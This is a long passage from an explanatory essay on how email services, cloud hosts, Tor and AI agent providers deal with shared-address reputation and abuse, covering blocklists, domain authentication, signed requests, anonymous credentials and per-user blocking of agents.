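Rob McEwen, who runs the anti-spam company Invaluement, took a narrower approach by launching a blocklist of the SendGrid accounts sending the bad mail. Readers pointed out that each message carried a number identifying the customer, so a filter could refuse one account and accept the rest.

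To get away from SendGrid's shared addresses, honest customers had to switch services or pay for a dedicated address. Florijn moved to Mailgun. Steven (2020), in *send grid email possibly on black list*, bought the plan with a dedicated address after SendGrid's support staff didn't reply. A company that sent about 50,000 emails a month considered doing the same, but it would have had to warm up the address, so it switched to Amazon. One small business said that when it complained about blocked mail, SendGrid tried to sell it a dedicated address. A service that sells dedicated addresses has less reason to clean up its shared pool, though it can lose customers to its rivals.

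Twilio, SendGrid's parent company, had bought the two-factor login company Authy in 2015. In August 2020, it told Krebs that it was working on requiring two-factor login. The requirement reached customers on paid plans in December, according to Twilio SendGrid's *API Key and 2FA Requirements Enforced Paid Users* (2020). Twilio SendGrid's *API Key and 2FA Requirements Enforced for Essentials Customers* (2021) extended it in February to all customers on the cheaper plans that use shared addresses. They also had to replace passwords with API keys in the software that sends their mail. Twilio SendGrid's *Customer Advisory* (2021) set a final deadline of March 24, seven months after the first listings.

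Several of Krebs's readers doubted that hacking was the whole problem and accused SendGrid of accepting almost anyone as a customer. Two-factor login does not stop spammers who open their own accounts.

### From addresses to domains

Receivers now rely less on the sending address and more on the sender's domain. Three standards make this possible. SPF lets a domain's owner publish a list of the servers that may send its mail. DKIM lets the sender add a cryptographic signature that the receiver can check against a key published for the domain. DMARC requires mail to pass at least one of these checks for a domain that matches the one shown in the "From" line, and lets the owner request how receivers should treat mail that fails.

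Since February 2024, Google has required everyone who sends mail to Gmail to use SPF or DKIM. Anyone who sends about 5,000 messages a day, counted by domain and not by address, must use SPF, DKIM and DMARC. Google began enforcing these rules more strictly in November 2025 and may delay or reject mail that breaks them.

Each business signs its mail with its own domain, so receivers can trace mail to the business that sent it, and two businesses can share an address and still have separate reputations. Word to the Wise considers the filters at Gmail, Microsoft and Verizon Media good at separating wanted from unwanted mail that comes from one address. A domain's reputation also follows the business to a new email service, as Twilio's *IP Reputation vs. Domain Reputation* explains, so a company can't escape a bad record by switching services.

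The change is incomplete. Microsoft blocked the business from the AWS forum for its shared address, even though the business had set up its DKIM signatures correctly. Signatures also don't help against a hijacked account, because the thief's mail carries the same valid signature as the owner's. And a spammer can register a new domain, so Spamhaus keeps a list of domains that appeared within the last 24 hours.

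Better authentication may have pushed abuse toward reputable email services. In *Why do reputable email service providers still get bad traffic?*, Plemel and Chandran (2026) write for Spamhaus that spammers now find it harder to run their own servers because addresses are scarce, infrastructure costs more, and receivers check who is sending. Spammers instead steal accounts at trusted services, or sign up for free trials and behave well for a while. Others put a phishing link in an otherwise clean message.

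Plemel and Chandran argue that this happens even at careful companies, because at a large company a burst of suspicious sign-ups looks much like ordinary growth. By the time complaints rise, the shared addresses may already be damaged. They recommend checking the domains and links in customers' messages against outside data before complaints arrive. Spamhaus sells such data. The article gives no figures for how much abuse the checks would catch.

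### What an AI provider could copy

An AI provider could send the visits of new, paying and identity-checked users from separate address pools and publish which pool is which. The provider in the earlier example has 1,000,000 users and 1,000 abusers, 800 of them among the 50,000 newest accounts. If everyone makes the same number of visits, 1 in 1,000 visits is abusive, and the shop that can tolerate only 1 in 2,500 refuses them all. With separate pools, about 1 in 62 visits from the new accounts is abusive, but only 1 in 4,750 from the rest, so the shop can admit the 950,000 users with older accounts.

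The shop still refuses the 49,200 honest newcomers. The provider could move some of them into the main pool early, much as Amazon mixes a customer's new addresses with established ones. If it picked new accounts at random, the main pool could take about 11,500 before its abuse share reached the shop's limit. A card check or proof of identity would help the provider pick out honest accounts, so it could admit more.

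A trusted pool would also attract thieves, as SendGrid's did, because people would pay for old accounts in good standing. A provider offering one should require two-factor login from the beginning. It should also avoid moving users to new addresses whenever sites refuse the old ones, since spammers do this.

Dedicated addresses would suit large business customers but hardly anyone else. Someone who books two flights a year would never build a record with an airline, and at Amazon's price the address would cost more than a $20 subscription. The address would also let every site recognize that person's visits as coming from the same customer.

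An AI provider can't fully copy this system, mainly because websites give it much less feedback than email receivers give senders. Gmail returns an error code identifying the rule a message broke, and gives senders a daily spam rate. Many receivers forward complaints to the email service through an arrangement called a feedback loop. Amazon tags each message so that receivers can count complaints by sender. A website usually tells an agent only that it has refused the visit, and its owner has no equivalent of the "Report spam" button for reporting a fraudulent order.

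Complaint rates would mean little for individual users. An email customer can get one complaint per 2,000 messages and still be in good standing, but a person whose agent makes 30 visits a month and places one order with a stolen card should lose the account. The provider therefore needs reports of individual incidents, and until it gets them, it has to sort users mostly by account age and payment method. Google asks every email service to publish an address for reporting abuse. An AI provider could do the same at little cost, and could ask shops to include the time of the visit and the order number so that its staff can find the user.

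## Containing abuse and clearing blocked addresses, as cloud hosts do

An AI provider without its own data centers runs its agents on machines rented by the hour from a cloud host such as Amazon or Microsoft. Each machine comes with an internet address. When a customer stops renting a machine, the host gives its address to someone else, because much of the internet still depends on IPv4, an older system with only about 4.3 billion addresses. A new customer may get an address that a spammer used the day before, and find that mail servers refuse their messages.

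Cloud tenants mostly use the same address one after another, while customers of an email service share one at the same time. If a receiver blocks only an abusive tenant's address, the tenant can give up the machine and rent another with a similar address, so receivers often block the neighboring addresses too, commonly in ranges of 256.

### From one address to a whole network

Spamhaus's main blocklist has 30,000 to 40,000 entries at a time, some for a single address and others for thousands. A post on NANOG, a mailing list for network operators, reproduces the record of one host, esited.com. In December 2013, Spamhaus listed two of its addresses, one for a spam site and one for a page that redirected visitors to spam. In June 2014 it listed one of those two and another address because spammers' domains relied on them. By 2015 it had listed the whole block of 2,048 addresses containing all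 three. It also listed at least four of the host's other ranges in 2014, two of them with 8,192 addresses each.

Spamhaus sometimes starts with an informational entry, which warns the host but blocks nothing. When it makes a full listing, it emails the host. If the problem persists, Spamhaus may list wider ranges, the host's own machines or its entire network. Spamhaus (2024) calls this escalation a last resort that it uses very rarely. Escalation depends more on how the host responds than on the amount of abuse. The triggers include ignoring listings for a long time, refusing to act, and dishonesty, such as claiming to have removed a spammer who keeps reappearing.

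Escalation works by making the host lose money. Suppose a host ignores complaints about a spammer who pays it $500 a month. If Spamhaus then lists 2,048 addresses that rent for $10 a month each, and a fifth of the tenants leave, the host loses about $4,100 a month to keep a $500 customer. But most of the tenants whose mail is blocked have done nothing wrong. A network-wide listing may even hurt other hosting companies, since many share a network with seven others on average, according to a finding cited in *Rotten Apples or Bad Harvest?* (Tajalizadehkhoob, Böhme and colleagues, 2017).

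The threat of having their whole network listed can also make hosts overreact. In a 2019 dispute on the NANOG mailing list, a man who held address ranges complained that his host feared this and stopped carrying any range that Spamhaus listed, regardless of the reason for the listing. This is one side's account. Satchell (2019), who had handled abuse at a web host, replied in *Elad Cohen, show us!* that an earlier blocklist, SPEWS, had been much harsher.

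Spamhaus also lists some senders for no obvious reason. In August 2025, according to the NANOG mailing list (2025), one of Spamhaus's blocklists included the server that sends out that mailing list. An email delivery specialist wrote there that Spamhaus occasionally listed honest clients of his and was normally quick to fix it.

### Getting off the list

Only the host can ask Spamhaus to remove an address from its main blocklist. A tenant has to fix the problem described in the entry, then persuade the host's abuse staff to send the request with an explanation of the fix. An honest tenant in a listed range has nothing to fix and can only press the host to act, or leave.

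Spamhaus' *Frequently asked questions* describes what a host should do about a spammer who has a machine to himself:

1. Shut down or disconnect the machine.
2. Delete the entries that connect the spammer's domains to the host's name servers, which translate domain names into addresses.
3. Reset the reverse entries, which give a name for each address.
4. Stop accepting mail for the customer.
5. Remove the customer's name from the public registration of the addresses.

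The host then asks Spamhaus to remove the address, which is free. Spamhaus rebuilds the list every five minutes, so a removal takes effect soon after its staff approve it. Spamhaus says hosts can also view a map of their listed addresses in each block of 256 and see which have been listed longest.

### What hosts do, and what honest tenants pay for it

Hosts are free to ignore the industry's advice on preventing abuse, and their practices vary widely, according to *Security Reputation Metrics* (2023). Four measures are common or often recommended, and each puts some of the burden on honest tenants.

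**Closed outgoing mail.** Mail servers deliver messages to each other through a channel called port 25. Spamhaus advises networks to allow outgoing mail on this port only from their own mail server. Some hosts keep the port closed on new machines until the tenant asks to open it. Most tenants are unaffected because few run a mail server, but those who do must apply and wait, or pay an email service and share its addresses with other customers.

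**Limits on new accounts.** A host may let new customers rent only a few machines until they have paid some bills. This slows down fraudsters, but it also delays an honest startup that needs fifty machines today. The best measurements of how sign-up conditions affect abuse concern registrars, the companies that sell domain names. *INFERMAL* (Nosyk, Korczyński and colleagues, 2025) collected domains that appeared on phishing lists between August 2023 and January 2024. It kept about 28,000 that were less than 90 days old and that a registrar or registry had shut down, to exclude honest sites that criminals had hacked. It compared the number of these domains with 73 features of the registrars and domain endings.

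Each dollar that registrars took off their prices was associated with 49% more phishing domains, and free extras such as web hosting were associated with 88% more. Strict conditions on who may register were associated with 63% fewer. Registrars that let software register domains or open accounts automatically had about five times as many phishing domains. These are correlations, and a registrar that offers automation may attract criminals for other reasons. *Insights and Clarifications on the INFERMAL Study* (2025), from ICANN, the body that coordinates domain names, adds that phishing domains cost $4.71 on average, compared with $8.62 for ordinary ones.

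Some of the abuse moves elsewhere. When the registry for China's .cn domains tightened its conditions and raised its minimum price from about 15 cents to $10, spammers switched to other domain endings, according to earlier research that Nosyk and colleagues cite. The registrar GoDaddy recently began requiring customers to have at least 50 domains to use its automated tool for checking which names are available. This also excludes honest customers with fewer domains, and nobody has yet measured whether it reduced abuse.

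A host can rest a returned address, leaving it unused for a while before giving it to the next tenant, so that short-lived blocks expire. Suppose a host has 100,000 addresses, rents out 80,000 at a time, and the average rental lasts 20 days. It gets back 4,000 addresses a day, so resting each one for a week would take 28,000 idle addresses, and it has only 20,000. Resting only the 2% that drew complaints, for a month each, would take 2,400. Tenants pay for the idle addresses in their rent. Resting doesn't clear a Spamhaus listing, because the host has to request its removal, and the host can't look up the private lists that individual sites keep.

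**A staffed complaints desk.** Spamhaus advises networks to publish an address for abuse reports and have someone with the authority to fix problems read it often. The desk usually needs a deadline after which it disconnects tenants who haven't responded. If a thief hacks a bakery's website on a Friday night and adds a phishing page, a 24-hour deadline could take the bakery offline before the owner opens the email. Nosyk and colleagues say a registrar can shut down a domain that a criminal bought, but shutting down a hacked one hurts its owner and visitors, so the host or site owner should remove the malicious page instead.

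Some complaints also reach the host indirectly. According to the *Study on Domain Name System (DNS) Abuse* (2022), large networks lease addresses to smaller hosts, and victims tend to complain to the large network, which has to pass the complaint on.

Quick removal probably doesn't deter criminals much. Nosyk and colleagues found that how fast registrars shut domains down had little effect on how many phishing domains they had, perhaps because a phishing page can collect enough passwords in a few hours. Quick removal still protects people who would have visited the page later, and it keeps the host off blocklists.

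### Why some hosts have more abuse than others

Tajalizadehkhoob, Böhme and colleagues counted the phishing domains at 45,358 hosting companies in 2015. At least half of the companies had none, the average was 2.8, and one had 11,455. The researchers wanted to know how much of this reflected negligence. They used a Poisson regression, a standard method for counts, in which the expected number of phishing domains at host *i*, written λᵢ, satisfies

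ln λᵢ = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + β₃x₃ + β₄x₄

Three of the x's measure a host's size, as the logarithms of the number of addresses it holds, the number it uses for websites, and the number of domains on them. The fourth is the percentage of its domains that share an address with more than ten others. Together the four explained 84% of the variation in phishing. The number of addresses alone explained only 22%, so dividing a host's phishing count by its addresses is a poor way to compare hosts. The 2022 DNS study divides by the number of domains instead, because a host can put 10,000 websites on one address.

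The researchers had to look up some facts about hosts, such as their prices, by hand, so they drew 105 hosts at random and matched each with the host most like it on the four measures. Within these pairs, hosts that charged more had less phishing. The price coefficient was −0.007 per dollar a year, so a host that charged $100 a year more would have about half as many phishing domains (e^−0.7 ≈ 0.5). Hosts with more popular websites, or more sites built with WordPress, had more phishing.

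The price result is fragile. It appears only when the model allows for differences between countries. That version includes just 82 hosts, because prices were missing for the others, yet it fits a separate constant for every pair and every country. The 84% result uses far more data, but it doesn't show that effort is unimportant, since the researchers never observed effort directly. A company's reliance on cheap shared hosting is also a business choice.

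Tajalizadehkhoob, van Goethem and colleagues (2017), in *Herding Vulnerable Cats*, checked 442,684 websites at 1,259 shared hosts for 15 signs of security effort, such as up-to-date server software, which they grouped statistically into four kinds. After allowing for the hosts' size, the four kinds of effort explained between 10% and 19% of the variation in phishing and malware. A host that moved from the worst tenth to the best in keeping website software secure could expect a quarter as many phishing incidents.

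The two studies are compatible, since size explains most of the gap between a giant host and a small one, but hosts of the same size can still differ widely. Much of this phishing sat on hacked websites, and patching can prevent such hacks. An abusive user of an AI agent is more like a tenant who rents a machine to commit fraud, which patching does not stop.

### Innocent people behind Tor addresses

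Tor is a network of volunteers' computers that hides who is visiting a site. It passes each request through three computers, and the site sees only the address of the last, called the exit. Many unrelated people share each exit, and Tor publishes a list of exits, much as AI providers publish their address ranges. Sites can therefore easily refuse all Tor users.

Estimates of Tor's abuse share vary enormously. Singh, Nithyanand and colleagues (2017), in *Characterizing the Nature and Dynamics of Tor Exit Blocking*, collected several from security companies:

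| Company | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Cloudflare | 94% of requests from Tor were malicious |
| Distil Networks | 48% of requests from Tor were malicious, against 38% of others |
| Akamai | A request from Tor was 30 times as likely to be an attack as one from elsewhere |
| Imperva | 48.5% of attack requests came from Tor, but only 6.8% of attack sessions after leaving out well-known bots |

The companies can't all have defined an attack the same way. If 48% of Tor's requests were attacks and that was 30 times the normal rate, the normal rate would be 1.6%, not 38%. A writer on the Tor Project's blog suspected that Cloudflare had counted all of an exit's traffic as malicious if any of it ever had been. Akamai also found that Tor users were as likely as other visitors to buy something, so a shop that blocks them loses customers.

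Singh and colleagues couldn't observe abuse on Tor without spying on its users, so they tried to estimate it from the complaints that people emailed to exit operators. Ten exits that the researchers ran had about 3,050 users at a time on average and drew 5.55 complaints a day, or 182 for every 100,000 users. At three other groups of exits, the figure was between 0.3 and 16. Complaints undercount abuse, since one email can be about thousands of login attempts and many victims never complain.

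In *Do You See What I See?* (2016), Khattak, Fifield and colleagues tried to connect to nearly every IPv4 address, both from Tor exits and from ordinary machines. At least 1.3 million addresses accepted the ordinary connection but refused the one from Tor. They also fetched the home pages of the 1,000 most popular sites through every exit, and 3.67% of the sites blocked Tor users. Some sites had chosen to refuse Tor, while others used automatic defenses that reacted to misuse by someone else on the same exit.

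Other measurements gave higher figures. The Tor Project's *Who's blocking Tor users?* (2015) compared simultaneous downloads with and without Tor, and about 7% of the Tor requests failed. Craigslist and Yelp blocked Tor almost entirely, while sites behind Cloudflare blocked it only some of the time. Singh and colleagues loaded the 500 most popular sites in a full browser and compared screenshots, which also caught block pages that arrive with a success code. They found refusals or extra hurdles, such as puzzles, in 20% of home page visits. When they ran the earlier study's program on the same day through the same exits, it found much less blocking.

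Blocking was worse beyond the home page. On 62 sites where the researchers could sign in, discrimination rose from 17% at the home page to 25% after the login step, though they ran that test only once.

The experiment with new exits is the most relevant to AI providers. None of the ten addresses was on a blocklist beforehand, but one blocklist had added all of them within three hours of their launch as exits. Websites discriminated against about 9% of page visits on the day before Tor labeled the addresses as exits, 17% to 21% on the day itself, and about 25% four weeks later. Part of the first increase came from a switch to a better browser program that day. Users of a new exit faced discrimination because of what other Tor users had done before it existed.

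Of the 84 blocklists that contained Tor addresses, 6 added exits by policy and the rest appeared to react to abuse. Even without those 6 lists, 88% of exits were on at least one blocklist, compared with 69% of the addresses of one VPN service, about 10% of another's, and 0.3% of a large university's. One paid list also included 35% of Tor's entry and middle computers, which never contact websites, and Khattak and colleagues describe a public list that by default covers all 256 addresses around each exit.

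### Home and mobile users who share an address

Tor users choose to share IP addresses with strangers to stay anonymous, but many home and mobile customers share an address without knowing it. Internet providers that are short of addresses put hundreds or thousands of subscribers behind a single address, most often in Africa and Asia, where providers got fewer of them.

Giotsas and Fayed identified these addresses in *One IP address, many users*, a 2025 post for Cloudflare. They collected more than 200,000 addresses known to be shared in this way, 180,000 that belong to VPNs and similar services, and nearly 900,000 with a single subscriber. A program trained on part of this collection sorted the rest with 98% accuracy, using signs such as the variety of browsers behind each address.

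They then compared how often Cloudflare's systems labeled a request as automated. The median was almost the same, 4.8% for shared addresses and 4.7% for the others. The mean was 7% for shared addresses and 13.1% for the others, some of which send only automated traffic. Yet Cloudflare's customers limited the request rate of shared addresses three times as often as that of the others.

Much of this probably happens because many subscribers share an address. If 300 subscribers behind one address each make two requests a minute, a site receives 600. A limit of 100 a minute, generous for one household, would block five-sixths of those requests even though nobody had misbehaved. The post gives only the ratio, not the number of people who lose access. Its labels also come from Cloudflare's own model, and traffic labelled "automated" isn't necessarily abusive.

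Reassigned addresses cause a similar problem. Spamhaus warns website owners not to use its list of infected devices to filter visitors, because the list includes home addresses that internet companies reassign, so the person blocked is probably not the one with the infected device. It gives the same warning about a list of address ranges that aren't meant to send mail, and says those addresses are not necessarily "bad."

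### Agents on rented machines

In a May post to the NANOG list, John (2025) wrote that sites increasingly decide whom to admit by labels that other companies assign to an address's network, such as "residential," "server" or "VPN," and not necessarily by any history of abuse. An agent on a rented cloud machine would be labeled "server" even if its address had a clean record.

Crawlers have pushed site owners toward blocking whole ranges of addresses. Jonathan Corbet, who edits the Linux news site LWN, wrote in early 2025 that bots were visiting from hundreds of addresses at once, each staying below the site's limit. He thought any defense would have to block ranges, but said it was hard to choose them without cutting off huge parts of the internet. Some people who replied were already blocking ranges. One blocked entire networks, compared the method to carpet bombing and was sure it had hit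 legitimate systems. A forum operator had blocked large swathes of cloud providers' addresses and expected to lose some VPN users too. These are complaints from a few annoyed administrators, so they don't show how common such blocks are, but an agent booking a flight from one of those clouds would be refused along with the crawlers.

In the CircleID article *IP Reputation for AI Teams*, Edvinas Bakanas recommends that companies running agents use addresses that nobody else shares. He works for a firm that leases addresses and gives no data, but a provider with its own address ranges does avoid inheriting the reputation of a cloud's other tenants. The provider should register the ranges in its own name and, as Spamhaus suggests to networks generally, give the addresses hostnames that describe their use.

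Even if a provider owns its address ranges, websites can still block them because of its users' past abuse. The new Tor exits faced more blocking as soon as they joined the public list, and a distrusted provider should expect the same when it publishes new addresses.

A provider can limit how far one abuser's damage spreads across its addresses by keeping each account on one block of them. Suppose it sends its traffic from 64 blocks of 256 addresses, and 20 abusers a month each get the blocks they use put on blocklists. If the provider assigns every visit to a random address, each abuser soon taints many blocks. If it keeps each account on one block, an average of about 47 of the 64 stay clean (64 × (63/64)²⁰), and nearly three-quarters of its users are unaffected. With only four blocks, the same 20 abusers would almost certainly taint them all. The method therefore needs many scarce addresses,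 more than 16,000 in this example, and it fails wherever a site treats the provider's whole published address list as one visitor.

Blocking whole channels, as hosts do with outgoing mail, would help much less. All the Tor exits in Singh and colleagues' data already blocked outgoing mail on port 25, yet 9% of the complaints that weren't about copyright concerned spam, including spam on forums and in comments. Exits that closed many more ports drew as many complaints and were blocklisted as often, because they still had to allow web browsing. An AI agent also works through the web, so a provider has to restrict what new accounts can do there, for instance by limiting how many sites they can sign in to each day.

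Limits on volume look more promising. Nearly 90% of the non-copyright complaints were about large-scale abuse such as floods of connections, scanning and password guessing. Tor can't easily tell which user is responsible, but an AI provider knows which account sent each request and can cap how many each account sends to a site. A cap wouldn't stop someone from placing a single order with a stolen card.

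The complaints also suggest that an AI provider could let individual sites opt out of its traffic. Icecat, a publisher of product information, complained of excessive connections from Tor in 2011 and 2012, and in 2016 eight exits were still refusing to carry traffic to it. The travel site Expedia also asked exit operators to stop sending it visitors. If an AI provider offered site owners this choice, its staff would at least know which sites refuse its agents, and the agents could tell users at the start of a task.

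Websites have no equivalent of Spamhaus's removal procedure, so a provider that has expelled an abuser must approach each site or intermediary separately. A site owner who added an address range to a firewall two years ago may have forgotten why. Blocks that expire avoid this problem. About a fifth of the non-copyright complaints to Tor operators mentioned a temporary block, lasting from ten minutes to a week, and only 18 of 8,370 mentioned a permanent one. A provider could ask sites for temporary blocks and have its complaints desk deal with the abusive account before the blocks expire.

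## Letting a site block one user instead of the whole provider

Even a block that expires within an hour shuts out everyone who shares the address. A site could spare the honest users if it could trace an act to one user rather than to the whole provider. The available technologies differ in this traceability, from signatures that identify only the provider to logins that can name the person.

### Signed requests

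Web Bot Auth is a method for signing an agent's requests. The provider creates two matching keys, which are long numbers, keeps one secret and publishes the other. Its software uses the secret key to compute a signature over parts of each request, such as the site's name and an expiry time. The site or its intermediary checks the signature against the published key. Nobody can forge a signature without the secret key, and someone who copies a signature can use it only at the same site and only until it expires.

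In slides for the IETF (Internet Engineering Task Force), which writes internet standards, Cloudflare summarized the meaning of a signature as "This request is Bot X." Cloudflare says that it, OpenAI, Google and AWS all sign requests from their platforms. Lohe and Allen explain in *Securing agentic commerce* that Visa and Mastercard built their systems for recognizing shopping agents on Web Bot Auth.

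The provider's signature shows a site which provider sent the request but nothing about the user. A site that bans a signature therefore bans all of that provider's users. The abuser can return through another provider, or with an unsigned agent that looks like an ordinary browser. Signatures do protect the provider from impostors. This matters because Anthropic's real fetcher could open most of the pages that had blocked an imitation of it.

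A provider can shrink the group a site has to block by using several signatures. Lee gives the example of Cloudflare's Browser Rendering service, which rents out browsers. URL Scanner, a tool that runs on the service, has its own signature, so a site can admit it and refuse the other rented browsers. An AI provider could likewise use one key for customers who have passed an identity check and another for new accounts. Sites could then tell the two groups apart, as they can with separate address pools, without the provider using up more addresses.

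### Anonymous credentials

An anonymous credential lets a user prove something, such as having passed a check, without revealing who they are. The most established system is Privacy Pass, which Cloudflare has supported since 2019. Cloudflare handles billions of Privacy Pass tokens a day, mainly for relay services that hide their customers' IP addresses from websites.

An "attester" checks the user, and an "issuer" that trusts the attester supplies the tokens. The user's software stores the tokens and uses up one on each visit to a site that trusts the issuer. An AI provider could be both attester and issuer, giving tokens only to accounts with a good payment record.

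To keep the user anonymous, the issuer signs each token without seeing it. In an example with small numbers, the issuer publishes N = 33 and e = 3 and keeps d = 7 secret. The user wants a signature on the number m = 2 and picks a random number, r = 5, to disguise it. All arithmetic is mod 33, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 33.

1. The user sends m × rᵉ = 2 × 5³ = 250, which leaves 19.
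2. The issuer raises 19 to the power d and returns the result, 13.
3. The user removes r by multiplying 13 by 20, because 5 × 20 leaves 1. The result, 29, is the signature on 2.
4. The site checks that 29³ leaves 2.

The issuer has seen only 19 and 13, and the site sees only 2 and 29. Even if they combine their records, they can't match the token to a user, because for any other user's request there is a value of r that would connect it to the token just as well. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long.

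The same anonymity makes it hard to ban anyone. The issuer can stop giving tokens to a user, but it can't cancel the ones already issued. Someone with 100 tokens who misbehaves with the first can come back 99 times, and the site won't recognize him.

Cloudflare is helping to develop two newer designs. With one of them, Anonymous Rate-Limit Credentials, a user contacts the issuer once and can then prove to each site, a limited number of times, that he is within his allowance. This stops one user from copying a whole catalog, but not from placing a single order with a stolen card.

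With Anonymous Credit Tokens, a site can issue credits to its visitors, take some back at each visit, and return them to visitors who behave. A user can then show a good history with the site without giving a name, and the site can ban someone by not returning the credits, without learning whom it banned. But the site has to decide during the visit, and a chargeback arrives weeks later, when the site has already renewed the fraudster's credits and can't tell which ones are his. He can also ask for a first set of credits again, so the site has to be careful about who gets one.

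Cloudflare's *Building an open Agentic Internet* suggests that websites, rather than the AI provider, could vouch for users they already know from logins or past purchases. The sites would issue what it calls Private Access Control Tokens.

Tokens hide much less about a user when the provider hosts the agent, because the provider can check its logs to see which account made each visit. If a shop reports a fraudulent order, the provider can find the user who placed it, even though the shop can't.

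### Hashed User IDs

Sites that require an account can already tell users apart, whatever software they use. Cloudflare's Hashed User ID lets Cloudflare, as the intermediary, do this too. Cloudflare computes the ID from the username with a cryptographic hash, a calculation that always gives the same output for the same input and is hard to run backward. The same person gets a different ID at each domain, so two shops can't match their customers by comparing IDs. Cloudflare's *Account abuse protection* offers the feature in early access to enterprise customers of its bot-management service, which leaves out most small shops.

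Cloudflare's *See the agents, set the terms* (2026) announced new controls for agents on November 4. Records of logins and sign-ups now show whether an agent submitted them and which one, according to AiSeek's *Cloudflare adds personal-agent analytics across security and account-abuse tools* (2026). Each account's page lists the agents that have acted for it, so a fraud analyst can notice an unfamiliar one. The analyst can then block that account's Hashed User ID without blocking the agent for everyone else.

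The AI provider has no part in this. That helps when the provider is dishonest or unknown, since the ID comes from the user's account with the site. But the provider also doesn't learn of the ban, so the abuser keeps his agent and can use it on other sites.

A banned user can return by opening another account at the same site with a new email address. Cloudflare offers a check for throwaway addresses, which makes this somewhat harder. The ID also doesn't help at a shop that lets people buy as guests. And if a thief used an honest customer's account, the site ends up blocking the customer.

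### Logging in through the provider

Many sites have a "Log in with Google" button that sends the visitor to Google, which confirms who they are and returns a signed statement to the site. An AI provider could do the same for its users. The site would learn an identifier that stays the same across visits, and often a name and email address.

The site bans a user by refusing that identifier, and can tell the provider which customer caused the trouble. To return, the abuser needs a new account with the provider, which is harder to get if the provider asks for a payment card or proof of identity than if it asks only for an email address.

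Cloudflare objects that such logins make people register and reveal their activity to a third party. With a hosted agent, the provider sees that activity anyway, so how much the site learns matters more. OpenID Connect, the usual standard for these logins, lets the company that confirms the login leave out the person's name and give each site a different identifier for them.

An AI provider could attach an identifier like this to every request, even before the user signs in. A shop would then recognize a returning customer's agent much as it recognizes a returning browser by its cookie. For hosted agents, this is probably the best compromise, because the site can block one user without learning who that user is.

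### One abuser among 10,000 users

Suppose 10,000 people use a provider's agents, and each sends one to the same shop every month. One of these people orders with stolen cards. The provider has 50 IP addresses. If it assigns each user a fixed address, 200 people share each one.

| What the shop blocks | Honest users who lose access | How the abuser returns |
|---|---|---|
| His address, if each user keeps the same one | 199 | Opens a new account with the provider, which will probably put him on another address |
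| His address, if the provider picks one at random for each visit | Nobody completely, but everyone loses 1 visit in 50 | Tries again |
| All the provider's addresses, or its signature | 9,999 | Switches providers, or uses an agent that passes as a browser |
| His account at the shop | None, unless he stole the account | Opens a new account at the shop |

Suppose he places five bad orders a month. If the shop loses $50 on each bad order and earns 2 cents from each ordinary visit, as before, the fraud costs it $250 and the honest visits bring in $200, so it is better off blocking the provider than admitting everyone. Blocking only his address, if he stays on it, costs the shop $4 in lost business, and blocking only his account costs it nothing.

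But if he opens a new shop account for each order, the shop still loses $250 a month and may block the provider anyway. If the shop starts asking for a phone number that no other account has used, and this cuts him to three orders, the loss falls to $150 and the shop is better off admitting the provider. Blocking single accounts therefore protects the other 9,999 users only if opening a new account is hard enough for the abuser.

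### The trilemma

In April 2026, Cloudflare argued that a system for controlling access to websites can have only two of three properties: decentralization, anonymity and accountability. Decentralization means that no central body decides who may take part, and accountability means that people who misbehave can't easily escape the consequences.

The web is mostly decentralized and anonymous, so a visitor blocked by a site can open a new account and carry on. "Log in with" buttons make visitors accountable but take away their anonymity. A system that provided both would need someone to set and enforce rules, and Cloudflare says no widely used system makes the same party both anonymous and accountable. The closest precedent it can find is the certificates that prove a website's identity to browsers. Those work because the companies that issue them face consequences for breaking the rules, but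 nothing similar governs visitors.

The trilemma is a useful rule of thumb, but Cloudflare doesn't prove it, and the three properties come in degrees. A user with a different identifier at each site is anonymous to the sites but not to the provider. "Log in with" services are only partly decentralized, because a few large companies run most of them. Anonymous Credit Tokens can keep users both anonymous and accountable within one site, but a ban there doesn't carry over to other sites. For that, the sites would have to trust a common issuer, which would centralize the system.

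Cloudflare wants decentralization, privacy and accountability together. It considers decentralization essential to the open web and hopes that anonymous credentials will add the other two, though it admits that nobody fully knows how to build such a system. If nobody builds one, it expects sites to start requiring an account to read anything.

### Cloudflare's proposal for agents

In its November position paper, Cloudflare discussed hosted agents, such as Meta's Muse and OpenAI's dots. Sites could block earlier intermediaries, such as VPNs, and ask visitors to turn them off. Rijo reports that Cloudflare thinks this will stop working once agents make up most of the traffic.

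The paper's main rule, the "Intermediation Principle," is that the business relationship between a user and a site, and everyone's responsibility for security, "must be upheld regardless of intermediation." When a person sends an agent, the site should be able to recognize, serve and hold accountable that person just as if they had come directly. The provider must be accountable too, since an agent can do things no person could, such as work around the clock and in many places at once.

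The principle leaves open how much a site should learn about the user. Someone who looks up fares in an ordinary browser doesn't give the airline a name, but the airline does get an IP address and can set a cookie, which is often enough to block that one visitor. Equal treatment would then require a user's agent to provide an identifier that lasts from visit to visit, but not the user's name. The paper also sets out four levels of user identity, so a site can choose a level between a named person and a complete stranger.

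Cloudflare also announced a coalition, Trusted Agent Delegation, to take this work to standards bodies, including the IETF. It didn't name the members, so it's unclear whether AI providers have joined. Only providers can pass along information about their users, so a standard would change little unless they adopt it. Until there is a standard, Cloudflare's customers can see which agents visit, block some of them only on pages with ads, and act against single accounts.

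### When a site can block one user, may it still block everyone?

Pattison and colleagues argue that a person entitled to use a site should normally be able to send an agent instead. They compare blocking the agent to blocking someone who makes medical decisions for a patient, which amounts to blocking the patient. A site may have good reason to stop a customer from lending an account to a friend, because the friend might otherwise have paid for one. That reason doesn't apply to an AI agent, which would never have been a customer.

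Under their principle of proportional restriction, a site may restrict agents to prevent fraud, protect privacy or limit the load on its servers, but not to lock customers in or keep out competitors. The principle also calls for the mildest restriction that works, so a shop that can block one account will find it harder to justify refusing a whole provider. A shop that sells to guests without accounts, or can't afford the enterprise tools, has a better reason to refuse the whole provider.

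The paper also recommends that agents identify themselves and the person they act for. On sites that people can visit without giving a name, though, an agent should normally only have to show that somebody authorized it. The protection the paper proposes doesn't cover agents that hide what they are, since a site can't tell them from scrapers.

Pattison and colleagues' argument is weakest on advertising. They compare agents to ad blockers, which are legal, and doubt that lost ad revenue justifies a ban. This does little for publishers who depend on ad income. However, they would allow restrictions based on real costs, and they suggest that agents could make small payments for what they read.

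### First-time visitors and false vouching

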